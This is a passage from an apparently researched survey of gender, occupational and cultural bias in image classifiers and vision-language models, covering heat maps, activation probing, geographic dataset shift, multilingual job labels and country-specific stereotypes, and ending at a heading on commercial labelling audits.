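The obvious objection to all these tests is that nobody should ask a model to guess a stranger's occupation from a picture that doesn't show it. Xiang and colleagues agree, writing that such tasks rest on physiognomy, that a model should in theory refuse them, and that their study used them only to expose bias. A model that answers is using the face as evidence of the person's occupation, even if it spreads its guesses evenly between groups.

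People do ask systems to judge things about a person that a picture doesn't show, though the evidence is mostly about researchers. Xiang and colleagues cite a computer-vision competition on predicting traits such as trustworthiness from videos or images, and later work that used question-answering models to judge personality from one photograph. Siddiqui and colleagues mention recruitment and workforce analytics as possible uses, but don't document a case. None of this shows how often ordinary users ask what a stranger's job is. Some systems return labels without being asked a specific question, as commercial labelling services did when researchers sent them portraits of legislators. A zero-shot classifier has to choose a label from its list, whatever the picture shows.

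Many recent models decline to answer, which limits what the tests can measure. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four earlier tests and checked the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a refusal if it could not be used to compare groups.

| Model | Refusals on SB-Bench | Refusals on PAIRS |
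|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 81% |

These models are from 2025. The four that Fraser and Kiritchenko had tested on PAIRS generally abstained less than 20% of the time, so models now abstain much more often. Hirota and colleagues treat the refusals as a flaw in the tests, because they leave too few answers to compare groups. On SB-Bench, however, declining to choose is the correct answer, so a model that always declines gets a perfect score. Both readings are reasonable, since a model that declines does no harm on that question, but its refusal doesn't show how it would treat the same face in a task it accepts.

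In their own test, the researchers attached a FairFace picture as the user's photo and asked for a story about an imaginary person. None of the 20 models refused, and in all of them the characters' traits and occupations varied with the user's apparent gender, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.0. Part of each score is noise, because two finite sets of stories never match exactly. A model may also give a female user a female main character and then choose a job to suit the character, in which case the link between gender and occupation could come from the language model alone.

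Refusal rates can also differ between groups. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models, Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 49.1% to 64.7% depending on the group. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Suppose Qwen2-VL gave a demeaning label in 10% of its answers for both groups. It would then give such a label to 4.9% of the Asian people and 6.5% of the Black people, but an auditor who looked only at the answers would find no difference.

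## Experiments on hidden gender and on the cues models use

A model that labels a woman in scrubs a nurse may be responding to her face, her hair, her clothes or the room. Comparing the model's labels for matched images can show that her gender matters, but not which cue reveals it or where in the model it affects the label. To find out, researchers have mapped the regions of a picture that raise a label's score, hidden the worker's gender, and read or altered the numbers inside the model.

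### Heat maps of a doctor-or-nurse classifier

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) retrained VGG-16, a fixed-list network already trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 pictures for each occupation from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy at test time was only 82%.

To see why, the researchers made heat maps. The last filtering layer of VGG-16 produces hundreds of coarse grids, 14 cells by 14, and each grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a label would change if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the cells:

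$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial G_k(p)}$$

Here *s* is the score for the label, $G_k(p)$ is the value of grid *k* in cell *p*, and *n* is the number of cells. The result, $w_k$, is the grid's weight for that label. The value of the heat map in each cell is the weighted sum of all the grids there, with negative values set to zero:

$$H(p) = \max\left(0, \sum_k w_k\, G_k(p)\right)$$

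Suppose one grid responds to stethoscopes and has a weight of 0.5 for "doctor", while another responds to long hair and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with a value of 2 in the first grid and 1 in the second scores 0.7 and is highlighted. A cell that contains only hair, with values of 0 and 1, scores −0.3, which is set to zero. The map for "doctor" therefore does not show evidence against "doctor", and a researcher has to make a second map for "nurse" to find it.

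The maps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so a rule based on gender alone would have labelled 85.5% of them correctly.

Selvaraju and colleagues then added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number per occupation the same. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the example maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The researchers reported only overall accuracy, so the size of the gain for female doctors is unknown.

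### What a heat map can miss

In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether heat maps reveal how biased a classifier is. They collected 200 pictures for each combination of occupation, gender and skin colour, and trained five versions of AlexNet, an older network, on different gender mixes. They examined 200 heat maps per version by hand and counted those that centred on the face, head or hair. They treated hijabs, but not surgical caps, as a gender cue.

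| Men among doctors, and women among nurses, in training | Male doctors right | Female doctors right | Male nurses right | Female nurses right | Maps on face or hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81% | 63% | 57% | 78% | 19% |
| 75% | 78% | 73% | 77% | 79% | 20% |
| 50% | 79% | 82% | 77% | 72% | 16% |
| 25% | 71% | 78% | 84% | 72% | 18% |
| 0% | 67% | 86% | 86% | 54% | 19% |

Accuracy closely followed the gender mix of the training pictures. A classifier trained only on female doctors and male nurses even learned the reverse stereotype, and recognised barely half of the female nurses. But the share of maps that highlighted faces or hair hardly changed, and the balanced version still produced 32 such maps. A few striking maps are therefore weak evidence that a model is biased. Tong and Kagal found that labelling the pictures by gender and comparing accuracy gave a better estimate of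 the degree of bias than the maps did.

Their results support the main claim of the Grad-CAM case, that the gender mix of the training pictures can create the stereotype. It is less certain whether the rebalanced classifier had found good cues. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) calls the stethoscope a key device for telling a doctor from a nurse, particularly when the nurse is a man. But Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024), in *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, point out that nurses and vets use stethoscopes too.

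Covering the face would not remove all information about gender. A classifier in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) used indoor objects, such as ovens and beds, as signs of a woman and outdoor objects, such as skateboards and motorcycles, as signs of a man.

### Workers whose gender is hidden

Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied what models infer when the pictured person's gender is not visible. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters each.

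Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. LLaVA-1.6 mentioned it more often, and described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the maids and cleaners as men. The researchers then told the models to guess male or female in one word. The table shows how often each model guessed "male" for eight of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
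|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Chef | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

Makeup artist was the only one of the 15 occupations for which every model guessed mostly "female". No model guessed mostly "female" for an occupation in which most workers are men, so the departures from the labour statistics were all towards "male".

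Qwen2-VL sometimes answered "male" even after citing the opposite stereotype. When the researchers asked it to list its cues first, it linked one flower shop with women, added that florists can be of any gender, and guessed "male". The inconsistent explanations for FairFace portraits showed that such stated reasons may not be what produced the guess.

Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of the pilots and only 12% of the hairdressers, which matches neither the makeup of the workforce nor a common stereotype. One possible reason is that the figures differ in build, posture or the outline of their hair. An image generator told to hide a person's gender may well draw a broad-shouldered figure with short hair, and one annotator could easily miss this. If a group of people were asked the same forced question and also guessed "male" for about nine in ten hairdressers, the pictures would be a large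 part of the explanation.

A missing cue can also be evidence of gender. If most women in a model's training pictures have long hair or make-up, a figure with neither is more likely to be a man, even if nothing about it looks specifically male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs of construction workers and nurses and got similar results, but they used only ten pictures per condition, and the nurse set included doctors.

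Forcing a model to choose also exaggerates the default, just as it magnifies small gaps in job labels. In an earlier study, Sathe and colleagues generated 1,016 pictures of humanoid robots at work, told the model the occupation, and asked for the subject's gender, with "no preference" among the options. GPT-4V chose "no preference" for 95% of the robots and Gemini Pro Vision for 97%, while three open models did so for 16% or less.

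Among those three, LLaVA and CoDi leaned towards "male", but ViP-LLaVA, which is built on LLaVA, leaned towards "female". The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a robot is an unusual substitute for a nurse, but the result shows that a male default is not universal, even among closely related models. The four models in the newer study are small and date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are also a poor guide to how larger current models would guess.

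### How a male default fits with stereotyped job labels

In tests with visible people, models tend to give women the more female-dominated job. It might seem to follow that they should guess "female" for a nurse whose gender is hidden, but it doesn't. Suppose a model's associations amount to having seen these 100 people in scrubs:

| | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 50 |
| Women | 15 | 5 |

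The same associations produce both the male default and the stereotyped labels. If the picture clearly shows a nurse but hides the person's gender, the best guess is "male", because 30 of the 45 nurses are men. If it clearly shows a woman but not her job, the best guess is "nurse", because 15 of the 20 women are nurses. For a man whose job isn't shown, the best guess is "doctor", because 50 of the men are doctors and 30 are nurses.

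The guess about the hidden nurse depends heavily on how many men there are overall in the table, whereas the job labels depend only on how each gender divides between the jobs. If there were four times as many women, divided between the jobs in the same proportions, there would be 60 women nurses and 20 women doctors. The guess for a hidden nurse would change to "female", but a visible woman would still get "nurse" and a visible man "doctor".

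Real models may not have learned their male default from a surplus of men in their training data. The surplus in the LAION-400M training pictures is modest and is unlikely to explain why models label nine in ten hairdressers as men. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also doubt that counts alone explain the default. They point to a well-documented human habit of treating a generic person as male, which models could have learned from captions as well as pictures.

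### Reading gender from inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that answers "male" has any female association with the picture internally. They devised a measure called the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS, which they calculate in four steps:

1. They take 21 female words, such as "woman", "mother" and "actress", and 21 male ones, and turn each into a vector with the model's own text embeddings.
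2. They run a picture through the model and record the vector of each visual token, which represents a patch of the picture, at a chosen layer. A method called LatentLens converts these vectors into the same space as the words.
3. For each token, they find the 20 words whose vectors are closest to it. A female word counts as +1 and a male word as −1, and the token's score is the average.
4. They average the scores of the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

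The third step, for token *t* at layer ℓ, is

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k} g_i$$

where *k* is 20, $N_k$ is the set of closest words and $g_i$ is +1 or −1. If 14 of the 20 words are female and six are male, the token scores (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4.

Several checks suggest that the score detects gender. In pictures of one kitchen, the score stayed near zero when the room was empty, leaned male around an added man and female around an added woman, and separated the two when both were present. It averaged 0.001 across ten pictures without people. Shuffling which words counted as male or female removed 98% of the signal. Using 10 or 50 neighbouring words instead of 20 changed the gap between the genders by less than 15%.

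These checks mostly concern visible gender, which has a right answer. For hidden gender, the researchers compared LALS with a separate classifier trained on the model's activations for 200 pictures of visible men and women. The two correlated only moderately on the ambiguous pictures, at 0.52.

### A pink hat and pink scrubs

To test what affects the score, the researchers changed the colour of one item of clothing and kept the pose and scene the same. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs. These changes were about as large as the differences between occupations.

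This result is the clearest evidence in the study that a cue unrelated to the work affects how the model represents the worker. It also makes occupational and personal cues harder to separate, since scrubs are a sign of the job while their colour may act as a sign of gender. The researchers measured the change in the internal score, so the test doesn't show whether a pink hat would change the model's answer.

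### From the middle layers to the answer

The pattern of LALS across layers varies by occupation. For firefighters and construction workers, it leans male from the start and usually more so in later layers. For nurses and makeup artists, it leans female, peaks about three-quarters of the way through, and then weakens but stays female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leans female in the middle layers and then falls sharply, in some cases crossing into male. The models, taken together, mostly answered "male" for these last three occupations.

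Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that passes male associations and suppresses female ones. The female signal also falls, though less sharply, in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the pattern rather than create it. When the researchers gave the model only the name of a female-dominated occupation, with no picture, the female signal grew in the late layers.

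A filter could explain why male leanings grow and female ones shrink in the late layers, but so could a drift of every score towards male words. Measuring pictures of empty rooms at each late layer would help to distinguish the two explanations. The grouping of occupations is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Nurses and preschool teachers are in separate groups because the four models guessed "female" for an average of 57% of nurses and 47% of preschool teachers.

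An internal reading can correlate with an answer without influencing it, so the researchers also altered the activations. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they removed the direction that separates female words from male ones:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Here *h* is the vector of a visual token and *d* is the gender direction, with length one. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the drop of seven pictures for nurses is stronger evidence of an effect than the drop of two for librarians.

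A second experiment used three occupations that the models usually labelled "male". When the researchers added a female direction in the middle layers, Qwen2-VL's "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, and LLaVA's reached about 97%. Adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so the middle layers do contain gender information that affects the answer.

Adding the female direction in the late layers did not change the answers. The model may already have extracted the relevant information from the visual tokens by then. If so, a late fall in the tokens' score could not turn an answer male. The researchers caution that activations are several times larger in the late layers, so the same addition is proportionally weaker there. They have not identified which components cause the fall.

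The hidden female association may matter more when a system uses the vectors directly, as some photo searches do. In a preliminary test, 70–80% of the nearest neighbours of the florist and preschool-teacher pictures showed women. However, the reference pictures mostly showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the pictures may have matched by scene rather than gender.

### Swapping activations between two questions

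*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* looks for the layers through which gender affects an answer, using photos from the FACET and COCO collections. For a photo of a female nurse, the researchers ask the model whether it shows a female nurse, then whether it shows a male nurse. They record a layer's activations during both runs. They then repeat the second run with 40% of that layer's activations taken from the first, and measure how much the answer changes.

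Let *Y*(*q*, *m*) be the model's tendency to answer "yes", where *q* is the question and *m* is the question that supplied the layer's activations. With 0 for the true gender and 1 for the reversed one, the total effect and the part that belongs to the layer are

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)], \qquad \text{AIE} = E[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)]$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first language layer accounted for 33% of the total effect on FACET, rising to 59% in the middle layers and 65% at the last. The share was 34–35% throughout the image encoder. In InstructBLIP-7B, it rose from 11% to 50% across the language layers and was close to zero in the encoder. The researchers conclude that answers are most sensitive to the language layers, although no language layer they measured in InternVL3.5 exceeded 14% on FACET.

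The design makes this result nearly inevitable. Both runs use the same photograph, and only a word in the question changes. That word enters through the language model, while LLaVA's picture encoder receives only the photograph. The encoder's activations should therefore be identical in both runs, and swapping them should do nothing. The reported 34% looks like an artefact, and a further test in the same paper gives about zero for the encoder's first and last layers.

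The total effect is also a doubtful measure of bias. A model should say "yes" less often when the question names the wrong gender, so one that recognised gender perfectly would show a large effect. The experiment may therefore locate where models compare the gender in the question with the person in the picture, rather than where they link nurses with women.

The earlier *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) altered both pictures and text and found, by contrast, that the pictures contributed more to bias. It tested GLIP, a model that finds objects named in a text, and measured how much more often the model wrongly detected each object in pictures of one gender than the other. On COCO, masking the people in the pictures reduced this bias by 33%, while replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15%. The text was only a list of object names,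 so gendered words had little chance to affect the results.

The part of a model that seems responsible thus depends heavily on what the researcher changes, and it can also depend on the wording of the question. In the swapping experiment, when some questions to InstructBLIP left out the occupation, the picture encoder's effect rose to about the level of the language layers.

They also tested whether their measurements could guide repairs, by weakening six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time. A layer's measured effect correlated only weakly (0.33) with the resulting change in their bias score, and with only six layers, that correlation could easily be due to chance. The middle language layer had the second-largest measured effect, yet weakening it barely changed the score. Weakening the image encoder changed the score more, but possibly only because a model with a weakened encoder tends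 to answer "no". The researchers therefore advise against using these measurements alone to choose which layers to alter.

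## Comparisons across countries, languages and dress

Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink shifted how one model represented the nurse. The clothes, tools and settings of a job can differ far more than that between countries, but researchers have seldom tested whether occupation labels remain accurate across them. The role they have studied most is a social one, "bridegroom". Raters gave it the highest possible imageability score, although weddings look different from one country to another.

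### Bridegrooms from fifteen countries

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues first estimated where training pictures come from. They could identify the country of origin for about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images, a labelled collection from Google. About 32% of these came from the United States and 3% from China and India combined. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%.

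They then asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from communities the workers identified with. Two ready-made classifiers, one trained on each collection, scored the pictures by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right label. A probability of 90% gives about −0.1, and 1% gives −4.6. Both classifiers scored the Hyderabad pictures far lower than the bridegrooms in their standard test sets.

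The ImageNet classifier was likely to label these men "chain mail". Other wrong labels included "cloth", "academic gown" and "vestment". It had no label for a sherwani, the long and often embroidered coat that many Indian grooms wear, so a classifier that responded to the clothes could only give labels that fit them poorly. But the heat maps that Shankar and colleagues examined all highlighted the face. Since most of the wrong labels were for clothing, the maps may have been misleading. Unfamiliar wedding clothes may be only part of the explanation, because the Open Images classifier also gave pictures from Hyderabad lower scores for the label "woman".

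The researchers also collected web pictures from 15 countries. American and Australian bridegrooms got consistently high scores, while scores for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms varied widely. The paper charts these scores but gives no recall figures. A fall in probability from 95% to 60% would appear in the charts, but "bridegroom" would still be the top label, so the charts can't show how many grooms the classifiers missed.

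An image classifier also helped select the geolocated pictures, so any Pakistani groom it failed to recognise was likely to be left out of the test. The real gap may therefore be larger than the charts show.

The same comparison covered police officers, butchers and greengrocers, and it appears to be the only published test of occupation labels by country. Shankar and colleagues single out bridegrooms as scoring lower outside the United States, and report that some other classes scored similarly everywhere. That is mildly reassuring about police uniforms, but less so because the filter could have dropped the officers whose uniforms looked least familiar.

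### The Inclusive Images competition

Google researchers followed this up with the 2018 Inclusive Images competition. Entrants trained models on 1.7 million Open Images pictures, mostly from North America and Western Europe. The organisers tested the models on two sets with different geographical mixes, and entrants couldn't use a picture's location. *Adapting Convolutional Neural Networks for Geographical Domain Shift* (Ostyakov and Nikolenko, 2019) describes the winning entry.

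The score combined precision *P*, the share of a model's labels that were right, with recall *R*:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The formula gives recall more weight. The table shows how groups of the winners' models scored before and after they retrained the last layer on 1,000 labelled pictures from the first new set.

| Models | Familiar pictures | First new set | Second new set |
|---|---|---|---|
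| Original training only | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Last layer retrained | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Final mixture | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Retraining the models on a thousand pictures helped a great deal, but it made them much worse on the pictures they had originally handled well. Ostyakov and Nikolenko attribute most of the original drop in performance to differences in how often each label occurred in each set of pictures. They write that what a category looked like also changed between sets, but that these changes were hard to find.

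That conclusion and the bridegroom result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The competition used 7,178 labels, most of them unrelated to roles, so a failure on bridegrooms would barely change the average. Inconsistent labelling also lowered the scores. For example, one picture of public transport had the label "Vehicle" and a similar one did not.

In *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, Mahadev and Chakravarti (2021) found the competition's test pictures too noisy to assess fairness between people, so they tested the fourth-placed entry on 74 portraits instead. Although the model was built to cope with new places, it identified the gender of all 33 men correctly and got 23 of the 41 women wrong.

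### Later work on weddings

*From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024) scores photo search results on cultural diversity as well as precision, using pictures from 50 cultures. A search for "wedding" can have perfect precision even if all ten results come from one country, because every picture shows a wedding.

Captioning models can avoid a mistake like "chain mail" by being vague. *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) shows captions for Indonesian wedding couples. For a couple from East Java, one model wrote only "Man and woman in traditional dress", which is true but leaves out the wedding. InstructBLIP recognised "traditional Indonesian wedding outfits", and BLIP recognised Javanese ones but called them a "costume", a term that can be demeaning. A model adapted for the task named the jacket, headpiece and dagger. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each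 kind of caption occurs.

### Uniforms, headscarves and kitchens

There is almost no direct evidence for nurses, doctors, chefs, teachers and clergy. There seems to be no published test of whether a model recognises a nurse equally well in different countries' uniforms, a cook at a street stall as well as one in a restaurant, or a teacher whose class meets outdoors. Lui and colleagues changed the apparent race of chefs but kept the kitchen the same, so their experiment didn't test the effect of setting.

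There is slightly more data on headscarves. Gustafson and colleagues had annotators record whether each person in FACET wore one, because of an earlier finding that a model predicted "hijab" much more often for people with lighter skin. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether those people were wearing headscarves. An auditor could also use the record to compare recall for nurses with and without headscarves, provided enough nurses wear them.

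In the job-guessing test by Desai and colleagues, the models' explanations for their guesses often mentioned turbans, hijabs and bindis (forehead marks worn by many Hindu women), along with words such as "Indian" or "Middle Eastern". They rarely mentioned comparable features of other groups. The researchers did not calculate rates for dress, and the models' explanations were unreliable, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if a model treats a hijab as evidence about someone's job, it could fail to label a nurse who wears one as a nurse, even when her uniform is clear.

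Studies of household objects provide weaker evidence about occupation labels. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for homes in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some objects looked different, and others appeared in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

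The same two problems could affect roles, since a model that fails to recognise a stove may also fail to recognise the cook. But a role has other cues, including what the person is doing, and Dollar Street can't show how much they would help. Some of its "refrigerators" are pots that a family uses to keep things cool, so the label follows the object's function. Roles can be defined similarly, since someone teaching under a tree is a teacher even if the picture shows no classroom.

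### Western defaults in reading people and scenes

Part of the problem is the language of the captions in training data. *No Filter* (2024) points out that the developers of CLIP and SigLIP, among others, kept only images with English captions. A photograph of a nurse with a Hindi caption would be excluded, however clearly it showed the nurse.

The language model inside a question-answering system also affects its bias. For *See It from My Perspective* (2024), researchers trained models on different mixes of English and Chinese text. A larger share of Chinese in the language model's early training reduced Western bias on visual tasks, even when the questions were in English. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of finished models, but it covers only two languages.

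In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had four models match faces to countries. BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the United States was an option for both groups. A face doesn't reveal a nationality, so no answer could be right. When the text also named a trait, BLIP-2 matched 83% of South Asian faces to Bhutan for "hardworking" and 99% for "lazy". The adjective seems to have mattered less than the model's tendency to choose one country for each group.

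Western bias may partly be a bias towards what is famous. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025), which tested models on pictures of fires, reports a bias towards Western events that are prominent on the internet. Two Aya Vision models mistook emergencies for Guy Fawkes celebrations. But the larger one recognised none of the pictures of Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, and only 10% of those of the bonfire celebrations in Lewes, England. Models might fail to recognise a little-known European uniform for similar reasons.

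*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models perform poorly on non-Western traditions and can be influenced by a person's apparent ethnicity. Both this paper and *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (2025), which covers five countries, include clothing in their tests, but neither tests how models label the wearer's job.

*MiSCHiEF* (2026) uses pairs of captions that differ in a single detail. One pair describes a potter shaping clay on a spinning wheel, in Mexico in one caption and in Kenya in the other. If the wheel and the clay look the same, a model can tell the pictures apart only by the surroundings, the clothes or the potter's appearance. A model could therefore score well by treating skin colour as evidence of country.

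### "Arzt", "Ärztin" and the meaning of a label

The English word "doctor" doesn't indicate gender, but German has a masculine form, "Arzt", and a feminine form, "Ärztin". "Arzt" can also mean a doctor of unspecified gender, a use called the generic masculine. If a model labels a woman "Arzt", the label is correct under the generic masculine but wrong if the word is read as "male doctor", so the model's measured recall for women doctors depends on which reading the auditor uses.

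Zero-shot classification complicates this further because each form of the word has its own text vector. The table's example is a picture of a woman doctor, with invented cosine similarities and CLIP's usual scale of 100. "Krankenschwester" is the traditional German word for a female nurse, and "Krankenpfleger" means a male nurse.

| Label | Cosine | Share with two labels | Share with four labels |
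|---|---|---|---|
| Arzt | 0.250 | 35% | 15% |
| Ärztin | 0.262 | not offered | 50% |
| Krankenschwester | 0.256 | 65% | 27% |
| Krankenpfleger | 0.243 | not offered | 7% |

The model labels the woman in the picture a nurse when it has two labels to choose from, but with four, the labels for doctors add up to 65%. A developer who used the most familiar German words for "doctor" and "nurse" would have built a gender bias into the label list itself.

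The evidence on how models handle such words comes mainly from image generation. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, introduced MAGBIG, a set of prompts for 150 occupations in nine languages. They generated more than 1.8 million portraits with five models and used FairFace to classify each person's perceived gender. Their score is the average distance from equal numbers:

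$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|P(x) - 0.5\right|$$

Here *X* is the set of prompts and *P*(*x*) is the share of one gender in the pictures for prompt *x*. If 90% of the doctors and 10% of the nurses are men, each occupation scores 0.4. The average is also 0.4 if 90% of both are men, so the score doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a general male default.

All five models were biased in all nine languages, but the amount of bias was not clearly linked to grammatical gender. One model, MultiFusion, was much more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have gendered nouns for people. Replacing the job title with a description, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", reduced the bias on average but did not remove it. Prompts with feminine nouns produced images almost only of women, so the models could follow an explicit instruction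 about gender.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried the German gender star, which joins the masculine and feminine forms in one word, as in "Jurist*in" for a lawyer. It sometimes changed a male face to a female one but usually not the reverse. The models' software splits the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, which is the feminine word except for the star. In languages that a model didn't officially support, bias was often close to the level expected by chance, but only because the pictures had little to do with the prompt.

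M-CLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP, keeps the original image encoder and replaces the text encoder, so any change in a photograph's label between languages must come from the text. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) found that the accuracy of early models of this type differed greatly between languages, and that their errors also varied by the race, gender and age of the people shown.

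In a later audit, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested M-CLIP and two similar models in ten languages, including Hindi. They conclude that multilingual models have stronger gender bias than English ones. The audit is hard to use because its text and tables give different scores for the same models, and because it tested words about crime, warmth and power but no occupations. It therefore remains an open question whether the German word "Arzt" lowers recall for women doctors in real photographs.

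Translation can add a gender that the original text did not specify. *'Since Lawyers are Males..'* (2024) describes how language models may translate gender-neutral Bengali job terms into English with "he" for male-dominated jobs and "she" for female-dominated ones. A service that captions a picture in one language and then translates the caption could introduce a stereotype during translation.

### Secretaries in India and American statistics

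The stereotypes people hold also vary by country. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 jobs and household tasks. Americans strongly associated secretaries and hairdressers with women, while Indians associated secretaries with men and were close to neutral on hairdressers. Only Indians markedly associated waiters and bartenders with men.

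The American sample had just 30 people, but its answers for the 12 jobs correlated at 0.95 with US labour statistics. For India, the correlation with official figures was only 0.42, though it rose to 0.89 for five formal jobs, including doctor, teacher and secretary. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to official surveys that undercount women in informal work. If they are right, replacing American statistics with Indian ones would still give an auditor a poor baseline for street vendors or domestic workers.

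Kazemi and colleagues also tested eight text models. When asked directly who does a job, the models gave answers that largely matched the local survey. When asked to write a script or other media about someone doing it, they made the character male more often. The shift averaged 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2. It was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller when the prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English. These tests used no images, but if the language models inside image models behave the same way, an audit in English could miss a bias toward men in their Hindi captions. Hindi verbs usually show the subject's gender, which also makes it harder to describe a nurse at work without choosing one.

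Most occupational tests, including PAIRS, GenderBias-VL and the hidden-gender test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, use American jobs or statistics. *VisBias* (2025) likewise chose its seven occupations for their gender or racial imbalance in US data. An auditor who used these tests on a model for Indian users would count labelling a man "secretary" as a departure from the stereotype, though in India it may match the stereotype.

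### Who decides the right label

Asking local people is the obvious remedy, but few studies have recorded whether people in different countries agree about a role. For FACET, Gustafson and colleagues used annotators from several regions and combined three opinions on each person's skin tone. They apparently relied on one annotator for the occupation, though, so the labels can't be used to measure how often a Kenyan and an American would disagree about who is a nurse. DeVries and colleagues had only annotators living in the United States judge their Dollar Street results, but thought this had very little effect.

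The closest evidence again concerns objects. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), 44 annotators in five countries checked labels on household pictures. They disagreed much more about some classes than others and suggested alternative labels. But each picture had only one annotator per country, so national differences cannot be distinguished from personal ones. *CulturalFrames* (2025) found that, in a small number of cases, annotators noticed different faults in the same generated image, possibly because of their backgrounds.

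A majority vote could worsen the problem by removing correct labels, for instance when one annotator in five recognises a Pakistani groom and the other four see a man in ornate clothes. Local knowledge should count for more in this case, because the other four don't know how Pakistani grooms dress. It is less decisive when countries define a job differently, for instance when they disagree about which hospital staff count as nurses. A dataset could then keep each country's label, and an auditor could score a model against the labels of the country where people will use it.

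## Audits of commercial image-labelling services

Researchers could download many of the models discussed so far and read their probabilities directly. Commercial labelling services give outsiders much less information. A customer sends a picture and gets back labels, often with confidence scores, but can't see the full list of possible labels or the training pictures. *To “See” is to Stereotype* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2020) describes how online shops and dating apps have used these services. The main audits date from 2018 to 2021, so their results describe the services as they were then.

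### Hundreds of people with the same job

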